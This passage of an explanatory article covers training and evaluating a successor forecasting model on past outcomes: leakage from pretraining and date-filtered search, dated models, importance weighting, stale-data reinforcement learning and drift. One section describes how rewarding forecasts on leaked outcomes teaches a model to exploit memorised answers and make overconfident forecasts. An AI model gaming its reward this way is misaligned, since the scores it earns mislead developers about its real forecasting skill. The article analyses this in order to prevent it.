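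Leakage depended heavily on the subject. The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, leaving gaps of 0.010 and 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that models memorise heavily reported events such as elections more deeply. This is fairly encouraging for a manufacturer with obscure suppliers. But 0.010 is the size of FutureSearch's lead over the best single model, so even the smallest remaining gap could make a successor look better than it is.

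The manufacturer could also replace each supplier's name with a code, which makes it harder for the model to recall what happened to that supplier. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) object in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* that this kind of masking can destroy information. The foundry's products and location might also identify it anyway, and masking doesn't remove what the model knows about the wider economy.

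One easy check is to give the successor only the suppliers' names and the date. If its forecasts are much higher for the 29 that failed than for the rest, its training data may include reports of the failures. The gap may also just reflect information about which firms were already weak in 2025, so the manufacturer should run the same check on a model with an earlier cutoff.

### Search results from the future

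A successor with an early cutoff can still find the answer if it searches the live web. Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters to reconstruct what was public on the decision date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well the filters work. They collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions on Google, and nearly as many on DuckDuckGo, requesting only pages from before each question opened. A language model with access to the outcome then rated how much each page revealed about it.

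On Google, 71 per cent of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the permitted date, and 41 per cent had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81 and 55 per cent. The rating model agreed with human reviewers on about three quarters of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

Some pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others showed new headlines beside an old article, or displayed the wrong date. A page can also leak the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

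El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. The model scored 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information. With the leaking pages, its score improved to 0.108. An evaluator who didn't check the pages would have mistaken all of that improvement for forecasting skill.

Ma and colleagues use a question only if the model's recorded cutoff precedes the latest date it may search. The software sets that search date, so the model can't change it. A second model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, reads every search result and discards any that mentions events after that date. In an audit of 10,000 results that passed this check, another model flagged 137 as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results.

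That rate is per result, but a forecast uses several. If a model reads eight results for each forecast and the leaks are spread evenly, about one forecast in ten includes a leak.

The researchers also ran four models on the same 300 questions with different controls. The scores measure how often a model picks the right options, with harder questions worth more points. Guessing would earn about 34 out of 100.

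| Model | No search | Date filter and content check | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the content check added between 12.7 and 16.4 points. That is more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main experiment, so a lax search filter can matter more than the choice of model. The check had discarded more than half of the search results, including legitimate ones such as schedules of future events, so not all of the extra points came from leakage.

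Search with the content check helped these models a great deal, whereas clean pages hardly helped in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that El Lahib and colleagues stopped the search on the day each question opened, while Ma and colleagues allowed it up to the day before the question resolved, when much of the uncertainty may already have gone. Good results under Ma and colleagues' protocol are therefore weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

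One of Ma and colleagues' questions, about a race in Monaco, also had the wrong resolution date. A report of the race had appeared on the last day the models could search. To avoid a similar error, the manufacturer should record the date when news of an insolvency first became public, which may be earlier than the date of the register entry.

These controls only keep the answer out of the search results. They don't make a question usable again once its answer is in the successor's training text. For the foundry, the manufacturer can avoid live search by using its frozen copies.

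### Leakage through the question and the training order

Knowing that a question has already resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose that in September 2025 the manufacturer had also asked whether each supplier would fail before 2030. By December 2026, the only resolved questions are about suppliers that failed, because a supplier still in business could fail later. A successor that trains on these questions would learn that the answer is always yes.

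Paleka and colleagues found this problem in published datasets. In one, at least 3.8 per cent of the questions had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10 per cent were trivial for a model that knew they had resolved by a certain date. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The manufacturer can follow this rule by asking about fixed twelve-month periods that have ended.

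Training on several questions creates another leak, because each outcome changes the model's weights. Suppose the successor first trains on the foundry's failure in August 2026 and then on a September 2025 question about another supplier with the same bank. By the second question, its weights contain information about the bank's later behaviour that wasn't available on the decision date.

Sorting the questions by date doesn't fully solve this. As Paleka and colleagues explain, a model that has already learned the outcomes of earlier events is in effect predicting the next one from a later starting point, so it learns to forecast over shorter horizons. To train strictly on twelve-month forecasts, the manufacturer would have to finish with one year's outcomes before it used any question from the following year. It would also have to keep the outcome of each of the 400 questions within a year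 from influencing the model's forecasts on the others, for instance by updating the weights only once on the whole set, which is a very inefficient way to train a model.

### Models that stop at a given year

Another approach is to train models from scratch without any later text. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. They selected web pages by the date an archive copied them rather than the dates shown on the pages.

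Yan and colleagues also had to teach the models to follow instructions without exposing them to information about later events. Ordinary training examples come from modern models or people, so they can contain such information. To avoid this, the researchers had a modern model turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the document plus common connecting words.

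*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar series called ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. To check for leakage, the researchers asked each version to complete sentences about American presidents and major events. For events, 76 of 80 completions were correct when the event came before the model's cutoff, and none of 76 were correct when it came after. No version correctly named a future president either.

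Both groups used their models to estimate how much leakage makes share price predictions look better than they are. In the test, a model labels news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the company, and a simulated trader buys the shares with good news and bets against those with bad news. The researchers measured success by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns fluctuate.

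Yan and colleagues compared two ways of labelling about 61,000 sets of headlines from 2014 to 2024. Labelling each year's headlines with the model whose training text ended the year before gave a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. Labelling them all with the 2024 model gave 3.65, which is 14 per cent higher. A series of larger models by other researchers, with 4 billion parameters each, showed a smaller difference, 3.37 against 3.52. Some of the increase may come from better training text in later years, although Yan and colleagues consider that unlikely.

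He and colleagues compared ChronoGPT-Instruct with ordinary models of up to twice its size. ChronoGPT-Instruct achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 for a Qwen model and 1.76 for a Llama model. They conclude that at least 54 to 62 per cent of the ordinary models' apparent success would remain without leakage. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in ability. For example, a smaller Llama model with no date limit achieved only 0.38.

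In their earlier paper, the same researchers converted each headline into a list of numbers instead of asking the model for a label, then fitted a regression to predict the next day's return. ChronoBERT, a dated model with 149 million parameters, reached a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, close to the 4.90 of a Llama model more than fifty times its size. The regression can compensate for a model's weaker language ability, so the researchers infer that leakage is modest in this task.

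These results fit the differences between subjects that Li and colleagues found. Millions of documents mention who won an election, but few record how one company's shares moved on a given day. A small supplier's failure is probably more like the share price, so the manufacturer may face less leakage than someone forecasting politics. However, none of the share-price studies covered forecasts beyond the next day.

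Dated models can measure leakage, but they are too weak to replace the manufacturer's model. ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers beat a similar-sized Qwen model's in only 13 to 17 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, mostly because the Qwen model had trained on 31 times as much text. Yan and colleagues' 2024 model scored about 24 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. That model was also trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, whereas a supplier's file contains 25 documents.

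A large developer could make stronger models with early cutoff dates. Songrun He and colleagues trained their first ChronoBERT model on text from before 2000, then added one year's text at a time and saved a copy after each. The first copy took 460 billion tokens of training, and the 25 later ones took only 65 billion more in total. A developer that trained its main models in date order could save dated copies in a similar way, but it could no longer mix old and new text freely. For each copy it wanted to use, it would also need instruction data that contained no knowledge from after that copy's cutoff date.

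### What a leaked label can still teach

Suppose the successor has read that the foundry failed. Training it on this question with the usual reward would teach it to use its memory. Under the logarithmic score, an answer of 99 per cent earns −0.01, while an honest 20 per cent earns −1.61. If the successor remembered that a supplier had survived, an answer of 1 per cent would earn the same near-perfect reward. The training reinforces whatever reasoning came before these answers, even if the answers did not depend on it.

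The successor can't remember the outcome of a new case, but it may keep making extreme forecasts. If it forecasts a 1 per cent risk for suppliers whose real risk is 20 per cent, its average score is −0.93, compared with −0.50 for the correct forecast. A developer that looked only at the training scores would still see a large improvement.

The outcome is still useful in later forecasts. The successor should be given the fact that the foundry failed and, if its bank stopped renewing loans in 2026, that fact too. The manufacturer can put this in the files for next year's suppliers, along with the failure rate for suppliers with a loan due, 19 out of 60, as a starting point for similar cases. The successor can use this information without having to forecast as if it were 2025.

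Causal explanations can also help, but they are riskier. An insolvency administrator's report might show that the foundry had sold castings below cost for two years. The successor could learn to look for below-cost sales in other suppliers' accounts. But someone who already knows that a firm failed can nearly always find a reason, and many surviving suppliers may have sold below cost too. The manufacturer should count how often this happens among all 400 suppliers before treating it as a warning.

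The manufacturer can also train the successor to read files well without asking it for a probability. It could ask the successor to list every loan due within a year, or every customer that accounts for more than a fifth of sales, and grade the answers against the documents. Knowing that the foundry failed is little help in answering these questions. This training makes the successor better at finding evidence, but doesn't teach it how much weight to give it.

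A simple statistical model can learn those weights from the same outcomes. A logistic regression that predicts insolvency from the 2025 accounts has no pretraining data that could reveal which firms failed, so the old outcomes are as useful for fitting it as they ever were. By a common rule of thumb of ten failures per factor, 29 failures are enough for only two or three factors, such as debt, profit margin and whether a loan is due. The successor can then use the regression's estimate as one of its inputs. The manufacturer has to take the factors directly from the accounts. If the successor supplied them by rating how risky each firm looks, the outcomes in its training data could affect the ratings.

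## Learning from actions the old model took

The four days of production lost when the foundry closed are evidence about bringing in a second supplier, but they don't show what replacing the foundry would have cost. To estimate that, the manufacturer could look at suppliers it did replace on the old model's advice. But the old model probably recommended replacing mostly the weakest suppliers, so the results would reflect those suppliers' weakness as well as the effect of replacing them.

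The manufacturer can correct for this if the old model chose partly at random and someone recorded the probability of each action. It gives more weight to results from actions the successor would take more often than the old model did, and less to results from actions it would take less often. This is *importance weighting*, a basic method of *off-policy evaluation*, which uses one decision-maker's records to estimate how well another would do.

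### Reweighting the old results

Suppose the manufacturer buys 1,000 parts and renews the contract for each one every year. The old model chose between a standard contract and one with a penalty for late delivery. No single contract mattered much, so the manufacturer let software make each choice at random, with fixed probabilities. A contract succeeds if the part doesn't run out in the next twelve months.

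| Contract | Times chosen | Successes | Old model's probability | Successor's probability | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 900 | 630 (70%) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Penalty | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |

The importance weight is the successor's probability of an action divided by the old model's. The successor would choose the penalty for about 600 of the 1,000 contracts, so each of the 100 penalty contracts on record has to stand for six. To estimate the successor's success rate, the manufacturer adds up the weights of the successful contracts and divides by the number of contracts:

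(630 × 0.444 + 80 × 6) / 1,000 = (280 + 480) / 1,000 = 76%

The old model's success rate was 710 out of 1,000, or 71 per cent. That figure would have been five percentage points too low as a forecast for the successor.

In practice, the old model's probabilities would differ from file to file, so each contract would get its own weight. This corrects for the old model's tendency to choose certain actions for weak suppliers, but only if the recorded probability reflects everything that influenced the choice. If buyers overrode the model for suppliers they privately distrusted, the correction fails. The manufacturer also needs the successor's probabilities, which it can estimate by showing the successor the old files several times. A successor that has read what later happened to a supplier may choose with hindsight, which would make the estimate of its performance too high.

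### How much evidence is left

The 76 per cent depends mostly on the 100 penalty contracts. Each of them moves the estimate by 0.6 percentage points, while each standard contract moves it by only 0.04. The *effective sample size* measures how much this imbalance costs:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (900 × 0.444² + 100 × 6²), or about 265, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 265 contracts that the successor had handled itself. Its 95 per cent margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for the old model's own success rate.

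The effective sample shrinks quickly as the two models' choices diverge. The next table keeps the successor's probabilities and changes the old model's.

| Old model's probability of the penalty | Penalty contracts on record | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 962 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 265 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | No estimate |

The margin of 5 points requires one refinement. If the software had happened to draw 120 penalty contracts instead of 100, with the same success rates, the formula would have given 85 per cent. The weights would add up to 1,111, and dividing the weighted total by that sum instead of by 1,000 gives 76.5 per cent. Liu, Chandak and colleagues note in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) that this *self-normalised* version is more common in practice. It is slightly biased,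 but much less sensitive to luck in how often each action came up.

### Actions the old model never took

The weight is undefined for any action the old model had no chance of taking, because the formula would divide by zero. Researchers therefore assume *common support*, meaning that the old model had some chance of taking every action the successor might take.

A program may not detect that this assumption has failed. Suppose the successor would choose the standard contract 40 per cent of the time, the penalty 30 per cent, and a third option, keeping three months' stock of the part, 30 per cent. The old model never chose extra stock. The original formula gives 52 per cent, which is correct only if extra stock always fails. The self-normalised formula gives 74 per cent, which is correct only if extra stock works as well as the average of the other two. The manufacturer has no evidence for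 either assumption, so it can conclude only that the successor's success rate lies between 52 per cent, if extra stock never works, and 82 per cent, if it always does.

A better successor will probably often choose actions that the old model never took, because part of being better is thinking of options that the old model missed. The records don't include outcomes for those actions. The same problem arises if the old model always took its preferred action. That action then had a probability of 1 and every other action had a probability of 0, so the records can only be used to evaluate a successor that makes the same choices.

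### Fitted models and doubly robust estimates

The manufacturer can also fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the case and the action, instead of reweighting old results. The manufacturer then uses the model to predict the outcome of each action the successor would take, and averages the predictions. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) call this the *direct method* in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*.

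A fitted model doesn't need the old model's action probabilities, and its estimates usually vary less because no single case gets a large weight. It can also produce an estimate for an action that nobody took by extrapolating from similar actions. But it has to be accurate for the actions the successor prefers, which may have the fewest examples. If the fitted model predicts 90 per cent success for penalty contracts instead of the true 80, it estimates the successor's success rate at 82 per cent instead of 76.

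The *doubly robust* estimate combines the two approaches. For each case it starts with the fitted model's prediction for the successor and adds a weighted correction for the fitted model's error on the action that the old model took:

estimate = average of [prediction for the successor + weight × (actual outcome − prediction for the action taken)]

The mistaken fitted model gives a starting estimate of 82 per cent. The penalty contracts succeeded 10 points less often than it predicted, so the correction is 100 × 6 × (−0.10) / 1,000, or −6 points, which brings the estimate to 76 per cent. The estimate also stays accurate when the fitted model is right but the recorded probabilities are wrong. Suppose someone recorded the penalty contract's probability as 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the standard contract's as 0.8.

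| | Importance weighting | Fitted model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Fitted model wrong | 76% | 82% | 76% |
| Recorded probabilities wrong | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Both wrong | 56% | 82% | 79% |

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) states the general result that the estimate is unbiased if either the fitted model or the weights are correct. In practice both are usually somewhat wrong, as in the last row, where the faulty weights remove only half of the fitted model's error. The method also can't correct estimates for actions the old model never tried. For the extra stock, there are no cases to base a correction on, so the estimate relies on the fitted model alone.

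### When the results themselves are out of date

Now suppose that steel becomes scarce after the old contracts end. Suppliers find it cheaper to pay the penalty and sell to someone else, and the success rate of penalty contracts falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The successor's true success rate is then

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 60% = 64%

All three methods still give 76 per cent when the manufacturer applies them to the old records. The importance weights stay the same, because they depend only on how often each model chooses each action. The effective sample size is still 265 and the margin of error is still 5 points, but the estimate is now 12 points too high. The old model would now be the better choice, since its success rate has fallen only to 69 per cent.

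Liu and colleagues developed a way to reuse old records without repeating this error. They fit the outcome model to the old records only, then correct it with a smaller set of recent ones. Suppose the manufacturer has 100 recent contracts, ten of them with a penalty, and the fitted model predicts a 76 per cent success rate. Six of the ten penalty contracts succeeded, 20 points below the model's prediction for those contracts. With each of the ten given a weight of 6, the correction is 10 × 6 × (−0.20) / 100, or −12 points, and the estimate is 64 per cent.

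The margin of error is about 20 points either way because the correction depends on only ten contracts. If the manufacturer had divided the 100 recent contracts evenly between the two types, the margin would have been about 10 points. A company that expects to change models can therefore make its records more useful by trying the less favoured action more often where mistakes would do little harm.

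Liu and colleagues add a second step, in which they fit a straight line that predicts the recent outcomes from the old model's predictions. If all the old predictions are ten points too high, the line subtracts ten. This makes the estimate less noisy but adds a small bias that shrinks as the recent sample grows.

They tested the method on film ratings by about 2,000 users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. For each period, they estimated the ratings that a new recommender's choices would have received. When they added even just the previous 60 days of ratings directly to the estimate, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value much too rarely. When they used the older ratings only to fit the outcome model, the intervals were reliable, and the version with the straight line gave the narrowest ones.

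The method assumes that outcomes change only between periods, at known dates, and that recent outcomes are available. With twelve-month contracts, the newest complete results come from decisions made a year ago, so the correction can't account for a steel shortage that began last month.

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate results for a future date, which has no records yet, by using patterns that recur, such as weekly or seasonal ones. To predict results for next January, the method reweights only the records from earlier Januaries and uses a fitted model for whatever the season doesn't explain. A narrower category, such as the first week of January, matches the target better but leaves fewer records.

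Shimizu and colleagues trained recommenders on one month of data from a Chinese video app and estimated how well they would perform the next month. Their method reached an average watch ratio (viewing time divided by the video's length) of 1.67, compared with 1.48 for the best method that assumed conditions stay the same. Results varied a lot between the ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.31 respectively. In simulations where seasons explained little of the change, the new method did no better than the ordinary ones. It could help the manufacturer if deliveries are late every winter, but an unprecedented steel shortage doesn't follow a seasonal pattern.

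### Why the weights collapse for long texts

To evaluate a successor's choice of contract, the manufacturer can count how often each model picks each contract and ignore the wording of their answers. A developer that wants to train the successor on the old model's answers can't ignore the wording, because training adjusts the probability of the text itself. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has its own probability. The importance weight of a whole answer is therefore the product of the ratios for all its tokens:

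weight = ratio(1) × ratio(2) × … × ratio(*T*)

Small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply across an answer. The table shows the weight of an answer when the successor gives a typical token a slightly lower probability than the old model did.

| Typical ratio per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
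| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

Typical ratios are below 1 because the old model wrote the text, so it tended to pick tokens to which it gave a higher probability than the successor does. The weights must still average 1 over all the answers the old model could have given, so a few extremely rare answers have enormous weights. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, a typical ratio of 0.99 per token over 1,000 tokens gives an effective sample size of about one for every half a billion recorded answers.

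The same problem affects agents that take many steps. If an old model chose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, a successor that always makes a definite choice would match the whole sequence in only one record out of 1,024, on average.

Developers usually avoid the product by weighting each token by only its own ratio. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the resulting error that is proportional to e^*D* − 1, where *D* is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' log probabilities for each token. If the models differ by 0.1 per cent on each of 1,000 tokens, *D* is 1 and the factor is 1.7. At 1 per cent, *D* is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. The limit therefore guarantees a small error only when the models are nearly identical.

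### Experiments with stale training data

Nearly identical models are common inside a single training run. Generating answers takes a long time, so developers often generate a large batch and then update the model's weights several times before generating more. By the last update, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model. Researchers measure this *staleness* by the number of updates between the version that generated the answers and the version being trained.

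The usual protection is *clipping*. A token stops contributing to the update once its ratio moves outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction training is pushing it. This prevents the model from moving far based on old answers.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested this on OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems. Each batch of 256 answers served for 32 updates in a row. With fresh data the model solved 52.6 per cent of the problems. These are the results of two runs for each way of handling the stale data:

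| Correction | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Ratios without clipping | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| Clipped token ratios | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| Clipped ratio for the whole answer | 52.3% | 53.1% |

With clipping, staleness did no measurable harm. Unclipped importance ratios were no better than not correcting for staleness at all, and in one run they were worse, because a few tokens with extreme ratios had too much influence. The study used only one small model and had only one run on fresh data for comparison.

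Li, Li and colleagues did find that accuracy fell as the number of updates per batch rose, even though all three training methods they compared used clipping. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They propose a random test for each of the old model's tokens. Their method treats tokens that pass as if the current model had written them and applies the usual ratio to the rest. This improved accuracy for every number of updates but didn't stop the decline.

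In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a closely related model, Qwen3-8B, also learned more slowly at first when the researchers allowed older answers into training, most noticeably when answers could be up to eight updates old. Part of their remedy is to consider how much the model's probabilities for an answer have changed, as well as the answer's age, because an old answer is less of a problem if the current model would still write it.

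The number of updates is a poor measure for comparing these studies. Hou's updates used eight answers each, so 32 of them may have changed the model less than 16 larger updates would. The tasks also differed in difficulty.

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) went much further, to 1,024 updates per batch. They trained five models on mathematics problems for 4,096 updates and tested them on five sets of competition problems. The table shows average accuracy.

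| Model | Standard GRPO, 4 updates per batch | Standard GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

Standard GRPO, the training method described earlier for forecasts, lost between 4 and 9 points when trained on stale data. The researchers' modified version, μ-GRPO, recovered the loss for four of the five models. Total training time also fell by about a third on average. The reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the test problems, which could hide a decline late in training.

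The modification has two parts. The first widens the clipping range to between 0 and 5, because the usual range discarded too much of the useful information in old answers. On its own, this helped at first, but training later collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to answers that had scored below average. Training makes the tokens in such an answer less likely, and eventually one becomes so improbable that the current model would almost never write the text up to that point. Training still adjusts the tokens that follow. The second part of the modification therefore makes μ-GRPO drop a below-average answer entirely once any of its tokens has a ratio near zero.

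*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also traces instability with stale data to poor answers. It found that poor answers outnumbered good ones and tended to be longer, so penalties dominated the updates. Both results suggest that a model can learn more safely from old successes than from penalties for old failures.

Tian and colleagues also generated all the answers before training, then made 4,096 updates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 45.7 per cent, compared with 48.0 when it generated new answers every 1,024 updates. This is the closest of these experiments to training on a finished archive, and the drop in score was surprisingly small.

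But these experiments are still far from the manufacturer's situation. The answers were between a few and a few thousand updates old and came from an earlier state of the same model. The longest μ-GRPO run in the table took 51 hours. A successor from another generation may have different training text and a different architecture. It may also divide text into tokens differently, in which case there are no matching token ratios to clip. Mathematics also avoids world drift because a correct solution stays correct, while a contract that worked last year may not work now.

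### Successful examples and recorded failures

When the models are too different for reweighting, the successor can still learn from the text the old model produced. The simplest way is to train the successor to imitate answers that led to good outcomes. This doesn't require action probabilities, and the answers can come from any model. In the forecasting experiment by Ye and colleagues, for example, a smaller model improved by imitating a larger model's searches and forecasts.

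Imitation also copies the old model's habits. Of the 710 successful contracts in the example, 630 were standard and 80 had a penalty. A successor trained to imitate them would choose the penalty 11 per cent of the time, barely more than the old model's 10 per cent, although penalty contracts succeeded more often. If the successor already preferred the penalty, imitation would make it worse before the steel shortage and, by chance, better afterwards.

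Imitation is therefore better for teaching how to do something than for teaching which option to choose. If the old model found a hidden loan in a supplier's accounts, or wrote a penalty clause that held up in court, the successor can learn the method from the example. The manufacturer should check that the method contributed to the success, because many poor answers succeed by luck.

Failures need the same caution. Twenty of the 100 penalty contracts failed although the penalty was the better choice at the time, so training the successor to avoid whatever failed would teach it to avoid some good choices. A failure is more useful when it has a cause that someone can check. Suppose a court refused to enforce a penalty because the old model had left the delivery date out of the contract. The manufacturer can give the successor the same drafting task and check whether it includes the date. This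 test works for any model and gives a result at once, even though the original failure took a year to emerge.

### Written lessons

A different model can also use experience written down as a lesson in plain language. The manufacturer might write, "When steel is scarce, suppliers may pay the penalty and sell elsewhere, so arrange extra stock." The successor can read this before it decides, and its weights don't have to change.

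*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether such lessons transfer between models. In 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, an agent had to find the right rules among about 700 policy documents and make the correct changes to a database. After each attempt, it wrote a short lesson of the form "when this happens, do that" and stored it for later attempts. In the version used for the transfer test, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

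The researchers built one collection of lessons with Mistral Large, an open model, and another with Claude Sonnet 5. They then froze both collections and let each model use the other's. Compared with having no lessons, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points with Sonnet's lessons, and Sonnet's rose by 7 points with Mistral Large's.

The smaller gain is probably more relevant to someone replacing an old model, because the successor will usually be the stronger model. Sonnet improved by about 15 points with its own lessons, from 25 to 40 per cent, even though that average includes first attempts made before it had written any lessons. It improved less than half as much with Mistral's lessons.

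The test also favours transfer. The models used the lessons on the same 97 tasks that produced them, and the lessons had to keep important values word for word, so they could contain much of the answer. Success on new tasks would be better evidence that general knowledge had passed from one model to another. The bank's policies stayed the same between the writing of the lessons and their use, and feedback arrived immediately after each attempt. Both models were current and came from different companies, so the experiment didn't test transfer from an old generation to a new one. The researchers work for a company that sells the memory system they used.

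Transfer can also do harm. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier study, *MemCollab*, in which one model's notes sometimes made another model perform worse than it did with no notes, because the notes mixed knowledge of the task with shortcuts that suited only the model that wrote the notes. They also cite *Trace2Skill* and *SkillOpt*, which report that written skills developed with one model remained useful to others.

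The manufacturer can reduce this risk by storing the evidence with each lesson: the contracts it came from, their dates, how many succeeded and failed, and the market conditions at the time. Before using a lesson, the manufacturer can test the successor on old cases with and without the lesson and compare the answers. For forecasts, it can score both sets of answers against the known outcomes. For actions, it can check whether the lesson changes the successor's choices in the intended cases and no others. It should leave out the cases the lesson came from, because the lesson already reflects their outcomes.

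## How much weight to give older outcomes

Suppose the manufacturer signs one penalty contract a week. About 20 per cent of these contracts fail, meaning the part runs out within twelve months. Steel is slowly becoming scarcer, so each week's contract is 0.2 percentage points more likely to fail than the last, or about ten points a year. The manufacturer wants to know how likely a contract signed today is to fail. An average of only a few recent results depends mostly on luck. The luck cancels out in an average of many results, but most of those results date from when steel was easier to get.

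Let *n* be the number of outcomes in the average, *d* the age in weeks of the newest one, δ the weekly change in the rate and σ² the variance of a single outcome. The outcomes are on average about *d* + *n*/2 weeks old, so their average differs from today's rate by δ(*d* + *n*/2). Luck adds a variance of σ²/*n*. Together:

expected squared error ≈ δ²(*d* + *n*/2)² + σ²/*n*

A yes-or-no outcome with a 20 per cent chance has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, and δ is 0.002. The table shows the window (the number of weeks to average) that gives the smallest error. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points.

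| Age of the newest outcome | Best window | Error from drift | Error from luck | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 43 weeks | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 13 weeks | 36 weeks | 6.2 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 26 weeks | 31 weeks | 8.3 | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| 52 weeks | 25 weeks | 12.9 | 8.0 | 15.2 |

The last row applies to the manufacturer, because it learns the result of a twelve-month contract a year after signing it. Its typical error is twice what it would be without the delay. The choice of window matters much less. Averaging 43 weeks of results instead of 25 would raise the error only from 15.2 to 15.9 points.

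### More outcomes don't make up for the delay

A larger company that signs more contracts each week has less trouble with luck, but the delay affects it just as much. These are the typical errors with the best window in each case:

| Contracts a week | No delay | 52-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 10.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10.4 |

Results from year-old contracts measure the failure rate of a year ago. Adding more of them makes that measurement more precise, but the rate has since risen by 10.4 points (52 weeks at 0.2 points a week). The average of 15 outcomes from today's conditions would have about the same typical error as the average of an unlimited number from a year ago.

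In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result. If the distribution of the data has changed, a model trained on an unlimited amount of old data predicts no better than one trained on some limited amount of current data. They conclude that a competitor with enough recent data can overtake a company with a huge archive.

The manufacturer could try to correct for the delay by fitting a straight line to past results and extending it by 52 weeks. If the drift is steady, this removes the error from drift but makes the estimate more sensitive to chance variation. The typical error is 14 points with two years of weekly results, hardly better than before, and 8 points with four years. But the calculation assumes that the failure rate rose at the same pace for those four years and for the year since, and no completed contract can confirm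 this for the latest year.

### When the rate doesn't move steadily

If the rate moves up or down at random each week, the expected squared error is about η²(*d* + *n*/3) + σ²/*n*, where η is the standard deviation of the weekly change. The best window is then √3 · σ/η, which doesn't depend on the delay. With an η of 1.44 points, the rate typically moves by about ten points over a year, as in the first example. The best window is then 48 weeks, and the typical error is 8 points with no delay and 13 with a delay of a year.

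If a rate tends to return to a long-run average, a longer delay makes older outcomes more useful. Suppose that 5 per cent of suppliers fail in an average year, 9 per cent failed in the latest year on record, and half of any deviation from the average disappears each year. The best forecast is 7 per cent for one year after the latest record and 5.25 per cent for four years after it. The later forecast is very close to the long-run average, which the manufacturer can estimate only from many years of records.

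After a sudden change, the manufacturer sees no effect on twelve-month contracts for a year. Once results from after the change begin to arrive, it should drop the earlier ones gradually, because the first few new results give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If that rate has jumped to 40 per cent, an estimate from ten results has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

When conditions recur, as with deliveries that are late every winter, an outcome's season matters more than its age, so a delay of exactly one year does little harm.

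### Windows, half-lives and similar cases

A fixed window counts every outcome inside it equally and ignores the rest. *Exponential discounting* instead reduces an outcome's weight gradually as it ages. If the weight shrinks by a factor λ each week, it halves every

*h* = ln 2 / (−ln λ)

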